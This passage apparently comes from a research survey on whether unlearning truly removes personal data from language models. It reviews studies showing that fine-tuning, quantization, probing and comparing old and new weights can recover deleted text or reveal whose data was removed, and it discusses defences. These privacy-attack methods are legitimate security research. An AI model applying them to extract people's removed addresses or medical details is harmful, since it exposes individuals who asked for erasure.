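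A trained probe could still become a practical way to extract personal data. Suppose a developer removes the addresses of everyone at Maria's company from a model, but some of her colleagues' addresses are on public websites. An attacker could train a probe on the public addresses and use it to read Maria's address from the model's hidden vectors. Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiment resembles this situation, but it used news, hazardous biology and invented authors rather than contact details, so it is unclear how well such a probe would work on an address outside its training data.

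## Information that returns after further training or compression

Probing hidden vectors takes skill and intent, but people who download open-weight models routinely fine-tune them on their own text or quantize them, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Either step can bring removed information back. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. A company that hosts a model chooses the precision and can test the exact version its customers will use, but a developer who publishes weights can't test every version that users will make. Someone who fine-tunes a model to draft business letters may restore Maria's address without knowing that anyone had removed it.

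### Training on related text

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on a small amount of related text can restore information that the text itself leaves out. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove ten of TOFU's invented authors from Phi-1.5, a small open-weight model. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the removed questions and answers, leaving out any that mentioned one particular book by each author. Afterwards the model could often name the missing books. When asked about the famous works of the invented Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the original model named "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model named "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning, the model named "Le Petit Sultan" again. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

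Fine-tuning on text from outside the forget set can also bring back removed information. In another test, the team made a Llama 2 model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, removed it, and fine-tuned the model on general facts that GPT-4 wrote about three of the characters. The model then reproduced parts of the excerpt, although the facts contained none of its wording.

A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues is more relevant to names and addresses. They trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They next fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony" so that the model never saw "Mark" follow it. The table shows how often the pair came back.

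| Fine-tuning steps | Pair occurred once in the original text | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them in place, so restoring one restored the other. If the same happens with an email signature, fine-tuning on text that mentions Maria could bring back the address that used to follow her name. Strings repeated more often in the Pile were also much easier to extract, so the strings that most need removing may return most easily. But the experiment used two common first names, and a random string of digits may behave differently.

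### Recovery or new learning

A model might also answer correctly after fine-tuning because the new text helped it work out the answer. Hu and colleagues checked that their fine-tuning text alone was not enough to answer correctly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test to address this problem.

They count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer depend on it. Suppose Maria's phone number had ended in 7 instead of 4. After successful unlearning, the weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, if Y is the fact, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, the mutual information between the treated weights and the fact must be zero:

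I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can directly compute how much information remains in a language model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They have Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then fine-tune it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. Because the facts reveal nothing about one another, any accuracy above chance must come from information left in the weights.

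recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three unlearning methods in the study: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Because the questions were multiple-choice, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate above zero. If the original model got 70% right, for example, guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below the measured rates.

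The result was different for invented people whose random birth years the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate, and therefore accuracy, was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same later fine-tuning, so almost nothing had come back. Only RMU still had a high recovery rate.

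Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A model learns a fact in pre-training while all its abilities are still forming, and other knowledge may come to rely on the same weights. Fine-tuning adds a fact to a finished model in a short run, which another short run of unlearning can largely undo. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fine-tuning to teach models about invented people, make unlearning look safer than it would be for an Enron address learned in pre-training.

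Facts learned through fine-tuning can also return, as the recovered book titles showed. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the weights that stored them did not change. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. How a fact entered the model may therefore matter less than whether unlearning changes the weights that store it. This could also explain the high recovery rate after RMU, which trains only three layers.

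A low recovery rate in this attack does not prove that the facts were removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Shared sentence form

Many researchers assumed that text brings back removed information because it is about the same subject. In February 2026, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argued that sentence form matters more. They measured the similarity of two strings by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

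similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

"Call me at 555-0142" and "Call me at 555-0199" have 19 characters each and differ in two, so their similarity is 1 − 2/19, or 0.89, even though the numbers may belong to different people.

The team had a Llama 2 chat model unlearn ten authors from the TOFU benchmark and tested whether it could still give their full names. For example, one question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but asking for the full names of different authors. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

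The questions with the same form restored far more names than the questions about the same authors under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with the same form restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they mentioned the authors by name.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which subject matter had appeared decisive. The sets of more relevant text were also larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When the number of steps was equal and each model was judged by its best result at any point in training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. Subject matter can still contribute, as the toy experiment with names suggests, but a developer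 can't assume that only text about Maria will bring her details back.

Much personal information appears in fixed formats such as signature lines, message headers and contact lists. A user who fine-tunes a model on a company's correspondence trains it on these same formats.

Even general-purpose training data can have this effect. Of all these experiments, the one in *DurableUn* is the closest to what an ordinary user does. Khan and Sohel (2026) removed 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then fine-tuned the model for 50 steps on 200 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten authors from 0.028 to 0.436 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and from 0.011 to 0.222 after SalUn, which changes only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Methods that had failed to make the model forget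 left accuracy at about 0.6.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization can restore information without any training. A common scheme divides the range of a block of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight w to the nearest one. With N bits per weight, the step is

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

and the stored value is Δ · round(w/Δ).

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values round to 0.31875 and 0.33125, so quantization preserves the change.

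A small change can also survive at 4 bits if it crosses a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1, for example, a move from 0.345 to 0.355 crosses the boundary at 0.35. A change of 0.01 has about a one in ten chance of crossing a boundary, and any change smaller than half a step is more likely to vanish than to survive. The few weights that do cross a boundary move by a full step, which is much further than the unlearning method moved them.

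Most unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to avoid damaging the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, point out that popular benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, while Llama 3 8B was pre-trained with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. They tested the consequences on news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table shows the percentage overlap between the models' output and the original text of the books.

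| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with retain-set loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Rounding did not make the retrained model reproduce more of the books, so the text that reappeared in the other models must have remained in their weights. The model treated with plain gradient ascent still reproduced none of the text, but only because the method had ruined it. Models treated with methods that protect utility retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Two 4-bit schemes that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave almost the same results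 on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues also report the failure on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real people, but their main results concern published text. Khan and Sohel used TOFU's invented people. They kept the original model in 4-bit form and did the unlearning in an adapter, a small set of added weights stored at 16 bits. This is a common way to fine-tune a model with limited computing resources. They then simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits.

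| Method | Accuracy on forgotten authors | After simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter | 16-bit merged model | Merged model after real 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| Gradient difference | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.009 |

Simulated rounding of the adapter restored some of the answers. When the two researchers merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result with a standard library, accuracy on the forgotten authors fell. The restored answers are therefore a finding only about models whose users keep the adapter separate and round it. The fall in accuracy does not show that merging makes a model safe, because rounding may have damaged the merged 4-bit models' knowledge of all authors, and the researchers did not report how well those models answered questions about the retained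 ones.

The claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is also doubtful. In the simulation, accuracy on the forgotten authors was exactly zero at 8 bits for every method, including four for which it was near 0.6 at both full precision and 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits should not erase information that survives rounding to 4 bits, so the zeros probably come from a fault in the 8-bit simulation. Real 8-bit rounding of merged models raised accuracy slightly, from 0.070 to 0.110 after unlearning by gradient ascent.

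### Why information comes back

Relearning and quantization may restore unlearned information for the same reason. If unlearning leaves the weights close to their original values, a little further training or rounding can be enough to undo it. Khan and Sohel support this with an argument about slopes. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on Maria's email by 5 while moving the weights a distance of 0.1. The average slope is then 50, so moving the weights back by 0.02 could lower the loss by about 1, a fifth of what unlearning achieved. If a method makes smaller changes to protect the rest of the model, the slope has to be steeper to raise the loss by the same amount. But a small movement won't necessarily undo this much. Rounding moves the weights in many directions at once, and most of them may not lead back toward the original values.

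Fine-tuning does seem to lead back. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge from the weights. The networks learned to recognise when any of several clauses was true, where a clause might require, say, four particular inputs to be on. The team then removed one clause in three ways:

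- gradient ascent;
- subtracting a task vector, which means training the network further on the clause and moving the weights the opposite way;
- distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the old one on data that leaves the clause out.

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the pattern of weights that encoded the clause. The cosine distance from the original pattern (0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions) was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent and 0.017 for task vectors, compared with about 1 for the distilled network.

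When the team fine-tuned the treated networks on only the other clauses, the removed clause returned within 60 rounds of training in 46% of runs after gradient ascent, 83% after task vectors and none after distillation. The distilled network did not relearn the clause within 60 rounds even when trained on the full original data, but it did when trained on the clause alone.

Kodama and colleagues then tested whether the weights had drifted back by chance. They split the weights' movement during fine-tuning into a part along the line of the original removal and a part at right angles to it. After removal with task vectors, when the networks trained on other clauses or on the full data, the part along that line was typically 94% to 100% of the movement's length. For a clause with four inputs, random movement would average about 42%. Fine-tuning therefore retraced the removal, probably because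 the clauses shared features that training on any of them restores. Language models are far more complicated, but this result fits the finding that different passages share neurons.

Similar evidence comes from larger models. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compared the weight changes made by unlearning with those made by an attacker's fine-tuning on a Llama 3.1 model. It focused on the 50 directions in which the model's internal signals varied most on the text to be forgotten. These directions mostly represented common words and broad topics that also occur in ordinary text. They accounted for 34% of the measured change from the attacker's fine-tuning and 33–41% of the change from existing unlearning methods. The overlap could explain why unlearning damages other abilities and why fine-tuning so easily restores the forgotten information.

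### Methods built to resist recovery

Larger weight changes are more likely to survive rounding, so Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which raises the learning rate but changes only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. After 4-bit rounding, adding SURE reduced overlap with the Harry Potter books from 75.6% to 16.4% for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and from 66.0% to zero for NPO with a retain-set loss. But the retained-knowledge score for the first method also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Adding SURE to gradient difference lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2 even before rounding. Zhang and colleagues describe SURE as very sensitive to its settings.

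Khan and Sohel instead rounded the weights during unlearning and trained the model to forget in its rounded form too. Accuracy on the forgotten authors then stayed near 0.04 with and without 4-bit rounding, and fell to zero after fine-tuning on Alpaca. But accuracy on the *retained* authors was only about 0.045, compared with more than 0.5 for the older methods. This is not yet a usable defence, because a model that forgets nearly everyone in the dataset will pass a forgetting test without having removed anyone selectively.

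The two researchers overstate a real trade-off when they conclude that no method can forget well, keep accuracy on the retained authors above 0.50 and withstand 4-bit rounding. SalUn met all three conditions in one of three runs with its published settings. In that run, its accuracy was 0.013 on the forgotten authors and 0.564 on the retained authors, and after rounding its accuracy on the forgotten authors was 0.044. The other two runs narrowly missed the third condition.

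Yoon and colleagues addressed the effect of sentence form by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning it. They report that this suppressed relearning, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the rest of the model. Questions about authors are easy to reword, but a signature is harder. Models often reproduce an email address only after the exact wording they memorised, so a developer would have to include the original passage in the forget set as well as the variants.

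RepSelect, the method of Sondej and colleagues, follows from their finding about shared directions. Before each unlearning update, it identifies the directions along which the update is strongest and shrinks them. If λᵢ is the strength of direction i and λ_min that of the weakest direction on the list, the update's component along direction i becomes

new component = (λ_min / λᵢ) · old component

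A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps only a tenth of its component. The model then changes mainly in directions specific to the text to be forgotten, where ordinary fine-tuning has less effect. For personal data, the hope is that this changes what distinguishes Maria's email signature and leaves the general format of email signatures alone.

The team tested RepSelect on material that included RWKU's facts about real people. The attacker fine-tuned the model on some of the facts for ten rounds, and the team measured the probability that the model answered correctly about others. They allowed every method the same small amount of damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. On all three models, RepSelect reduced the probability of correct answers after the attack at least four times as much as the best of five older methods did. In a test on other material, an attacker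 who knew how RepSelect works did no better than one using ordinary fine-tuning.

Sondej and colleagues tested quantization and fine-tuning on unrelated text only for hazardous biology, where neither restored more than 0.1 percentage points of answer probability. A 2025 method trains a model to keep forgetting when its weights shift slightly, but in the same setting it resisted fine-tuning no better than plain NPO. Deeb and Roger also recovered information from a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, after trying enough training settings.

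The results from the two-layer networks suggest that distillation may be the most durable option, because the new network never contained the old weights. Sondej and colleagues note that distillation also works for language models but takes about as much compute as pre-training. A developer with that much compute could instead retrain the model without the private text.

None of the results here for these defences cover real phone numbers or email addresses. The closest test data are RWKU's facts about well-known people and TOFU's invented biographies.

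### What is known about neuron edits

Most of this evidence concerns objective-based unlearning. LACUNA is the best test of whether personal details removed by weight editing return after further training. Many of the email addresses it removed with AlphaEdit came back after fine-tuning on data about other invented people. Khan and Sohel also tested AlphaEdit, but their edited model still answered 57.5% of the questions about the forgotten authors correctly, so there was little to recover. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lo and colleagues in which retraining restored a model's knowledge after neurons had been pruned.

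The experiments introducing DEPN, REVS and Private Memorization Editing tested the edited models with prompts and, for REVS, readings of the hidden layers. They do not show what further training or rounding the weights would do. The JEPA-PRUNE paper warns that either may bring pruned content back.

Quantization would probably affect these edits differently because of how it rounds weights. A neuron whose output column is zero stays off at any precision, because zero rounds to zero, so DEPN's edit should survive if the developer has built it into the weights. Private Memorization Editing and MEMIT spread their changes over whole matrices and are designed to affect ordinary text as little as possible, so many of the changes may be small enough to be lost when the weights are rounded to 4 bits. REVS changes fewer columns, but each change adjusts thousands of weights to lower one token's score,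 and whether it survives depends on how large those adjustments are compared with the rounding step.

Fine-tuning is a greater risk for switched-off neurons. The old values in a zeroed column are gone, so further training on unrelated text has no obvious way to restore them. But DEPN can miss neurons that duplicate one another, and after its edit the phone numbers were still far more exposed than in a model never trained on them. Further training could strengthen whatever the remaining neurons still store. A researcher could test this by editing a model trained on the Enron emails, fine-tuning it on unrelated business mail, and comparing the exposure of the removed numbers with their exposure in a model never trained on them.

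## What a comparison of old and new weights gives away

If a developer retrains a model without Maria's email, fine-tuning or quantization can't bring the email back. But if the developer had already published the old model, other people still have copies of its weights, and altered versions of those weights remain in the models built from them. Anyone with a copy can still prompt it for Maria's address.

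The new version can make Maria's email easier to find. If the two versions differ mainly in what the developer removed, someone who has both can use the differences to pick out her email from the rest of the training data. If the GDPR requires notice of an erasure request, anyone who sees the notice will also learn that the old version contains something worth looking for.

### After exact retraining

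Comparing the old and new models can also reveal text that the old model would not have reproduced by itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (also known as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), showed this for models retrained without the deleted text. Their attacker has both models' weights, or at least their token probabilities, and knows how each deleted passage begins. They point out that users of open-weight models often save earlier versions, for example to fine-tune them.

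In an invented example, the old model gives "8" a probability of 0.25 and "7" a probability of 0.20 after "mkeller", so its top prediction is wrong. The new model still gives "8" a probability of 0.25 but gives "7" only 0.05. Only "7" became less likely when Maria's email was removed from the training data, which suggests that her email contained it. The attack favours tokens whose probability fell.

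The team fine-tuned two models on news articles, TOFU's invented authors and biology papers. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the base models with 10% of the data left out. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted sentence or, for TOFU, the question. The table shows how often the attack recovered the rest exactly.

| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
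| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The attacker recovered almost nothing from the new model alone, so the retraining worked as intended against anyone without the old version. For Llama 2, most of what the attacker recovered came from the old model alone. For Phi-1.5, comparing the two models added more, nearly tripling the amount recovered from the biology papers. In another test with 1,000 invented patient records, where the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, the attacker recovered 14% of the deleted records from the old model alone and 21% from the two models together.

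Comparing the old and new models leaks less additional text when the old model was trained on that text for longer, because the old model already reproduces more of it on its own. An attacker might also extract some of the same additional text by comparing the old model with the base model it was fine-tuned from, which had not been trained on the deleted examples either. The main experiment doesn't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the extra leakage depends on the developer publishing a retrained version.

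Neither defence the team tried was satisfactory. Adding unrelated text, up to ten times the amount they had removed, reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding enough noise during retraining reduced it to roughly the level of the old model alone, but the retrained model then did barely better than the base model on the retained text.

### After approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning leaves much clearer evidence of what was deleted than retraining does. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) warned that unlearning can allow deleted text to be reconstructed. *TRACE* (October 2026) described an attack on language models that needs the old and new weights but no knowledge of the deleted text, not even its opening words.

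The attack relies on two clues. A model stores a vector called an embedding for each token in its vocabulary, and in many models unlearning changes only the embeddings of tokens in the text used for unlearning, so the changed embeddings narrow down which words the deleted text contained. The second clue is the change in perplexity. Unlearning makes the deleted text much less likely, so a fluent sentence that is likely under the old model and very unlikely under the new one is probably part of that text.

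The team fine-tuned models for five passes over TOFU or a set of news sentences, then applied six objective-based methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. When they removed eight passages at a time from Llama 2 7B, the attack recovered 90–96% of them exactly, whatever the method. A version of the search that ranked sentences only by their probability under the old model recovered 8–38%, so most of the success came from comparing the two models' predictions. When 128 passages were removed together, the attack still recovered 71–74% after gradient ascent and NPO. On a smaller model, TinyLlama 1.1B, it recovered 65–80% when eight passages were removed.

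Compressing the new model did not reliably help. Rounding Llama 2's weights to 4 bits after unlearning left the recovery rate at 95%, probably because this form of quantization doesn't round the embeddings. Deleting half the weights weakened the attack, but it also cut the perplexity of the supposedly forgotten text from 16.1 to 5.1, which means it undid much of the unlearning.

The attack is much less effective in three situations:

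- **No access to the weights.** When the attacker could see only the token probabilities from both versions of TinyLlama, recovery fell from 76% to 55%.
- **Weaker memorisation.** After four passes of fine-tuning instead of five, the attack recovered 51% with the weights and 28% without them.
- **Exact retraining.** In the four-pass test, the attack recovered 5% of the passages after retraining, compared with 51% after NPO.

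The difference probably arises because retraining leaves the text out, while NPO and similar methods train directly against it. A developer who chooses approximate unlearning to save money may therefore expose the deleted text more than retraining would. The percentages would probably be lower for an address that appeared in only two pre-training documents, since these models were trained on every passage several times in a short fine-tuning run.

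Adding noise during unlearning cut the average overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 0.88 to 0.41, but made the unlearning weaker. Further fine-tuning on retained text helped somewhat because it changed many other embeddings too. A developer could also keep the embeddings fixed during unlearning, which would remove the first clue and leave the attacker in much the same position as one who sees only probabilities.

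*TRACE* did not test neuron editing. Edits such as REVS and Private Memorization Editing do not change the input embeddings, but comparing the old and new weights would show exactly which output weights had changed. With REVS, the change itself may reveal the private token. With DEPN, a column of zeros in the published file would show where the edit was, even without the old version. Anyone with the old version could copy the original column back.

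### What the new model reveals by itself

Someone who never downloaded the old version may still be able to work out what the developer removed. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) used gradient difference to train an adapter added to Llama 2 7B, making the model forget a single question and its answer. In their test, FUMA, an attacker sees five questions and must pick the forgotten one without knowing the answer. The table gives averages over about 100 treated models.

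| What the attacker uses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Loss on each question | 19.8% |
| Change in loss from the old model | 49.3% |
| Size of the gradient for each question | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the adapter relative to the other layers | 99.0% |

The model's answers and losses revealed almost nothing, so the attack works only for someone with the weights. Deepak and colleagues suggest that unlearning leaves the loss unusually steep around the forgotten question, which produces a large gradient. This fits Khan and Sohel's argument about slopes. The table also shows that an old copy of the model helps the attacker, since comparing losses with those of the old model raised the success rate from chance to almost half.

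With a longer list of 1,000 candidates, the attack still picked the right question 98% of the time, down from 99%. In another test with 30 models, it searched 2,878 questions about public figures and found the forgotten one in 90% of cases.

But this rate depends on the attacker being able to tell the adapter from the rest of the model, which a developer could prevent by merging the adapter before publication. Using gradients from outside the adapter, the attack identified the right question only 33% of the time. Deepak and colleagues did not test models in which unlearning had changed all the weights. They also trained for 600 passes on a single question and answer, because shorter training tended to leave the answer intact, and such concentrated training may leave an unusually strong trace.

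If the model refuses to answer, an attacker may not need the weights. As the example of Maria and Petra showed, a refusal given for only one person identifies that person. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, September 2026) turns this into a systematic search. The attacker sees only the new model's written answers, but has a collection of questions that the model still answers, some of which name the same people or companies as the deleted ones. The attacker can work out which questions the developer removed by putting different names into the collected questions and looking for unusual refusals.

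The team tested this on three models, three unlearning methods and three synthetic benchmarks, including TOFU. When a model had forgotten one person or one pair of companies, the search always identified them. It recovered 86–95% of the forgotten questions, counting a forgotten question as recovered if another language model judged that a reported question covered the same topic. Between 32% and 42% of the questions it reported were false alarms.

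A deleted question can be sensitive even without its answer. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. Even if the assistant never reveals the deleted answer, its refusal to answer a question about that patient and that treatment discloses the link. Ordinary tests of forgetting would miss this. On one benchmark, models treated with NPO reproduced none of the wording of the deleted answers, yet the search recovered 96% of the questions.

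The benchmarks contained only 24 to 223 names to search, all of which also appeared in the retained questions. A model trained on the Pile has seen far more names, so an attacker would need some idea of where to look. The method also relies on visible refusals, so a treated model that gives plausible wrong answers would be harder to search this way.

### Effects on people who did not ask for deletion

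Comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal whose data was kept in training as well as whose was deleted. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who sees the outputs of both models can sort examples into three groups: deleted, retained and never used in training. Most of their models classify images. The only language model was a 70-million-parameter Pythia fine-tuned to classify text, on which the attack scored 59–74%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

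Fu and colleagues also ran a simpler test that examines one model at a time. On a standard image dataset, it recognised 80% of the retained images as training data before they retrained the model without the deleted images, and over 90% afterwards. They explain that a model with less data to fit can fit the rest more closely. The increase is not conclusive by itself, because a test that labels more images as training data will also be right about more retained images. But *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also found, in another image classifier, that many retained examples became easier to identify after unlearning.

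Training with differential privacy reduced the attack on the Pythia model to about chance level, but accuracy on new texts fell from 46% to 31% or less. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the attack's score from 74% to 50%, while accuracy fell only to 42%.

There is more direct evidence for email addresses. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 prompts taken from web pages and recorded which addresses it produced. They then removed those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but others did. It took four rounds of removal before the same prompts produced no new addresses,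 and different prompts might still have produced some.

This resembles the privacy seesaw that neuron editing produced, but here the cause was exact retraining. Chance differences between training runs don't explain it, because the models retrained after a removal revealed more new addresses in every trial than five comparison models trained on the full data. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, which suggests that it had been close to revealing them.

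Adding data can have the same effect. When Borkar and colleagues trained on ten times as many addresses, the number they could extract from the original tenth rose more than sevenfold. They also found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only later in training, after the model had seen other text with similar names. When they repeated the relevant part of the training without the overlapping text, only 10 of those addresses became extractable. A company that fine-tunes a published model on its own correspondence could therefore expose an address from the original training data that no earlier test had extracted.

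Borkar and colleagues' results mean that a developer who uses exact retraining has to repeat the extraction tests after each removal for everyone in the data, not just for the people who asked to be removed. If the developer publishes a new version after every round, each release gives attackers another pair of models to compare. Completing all the rounds before the first release would avoid this, but deletion requests usually arrive later. Borkar and colleagues did not test approximate unlearning.
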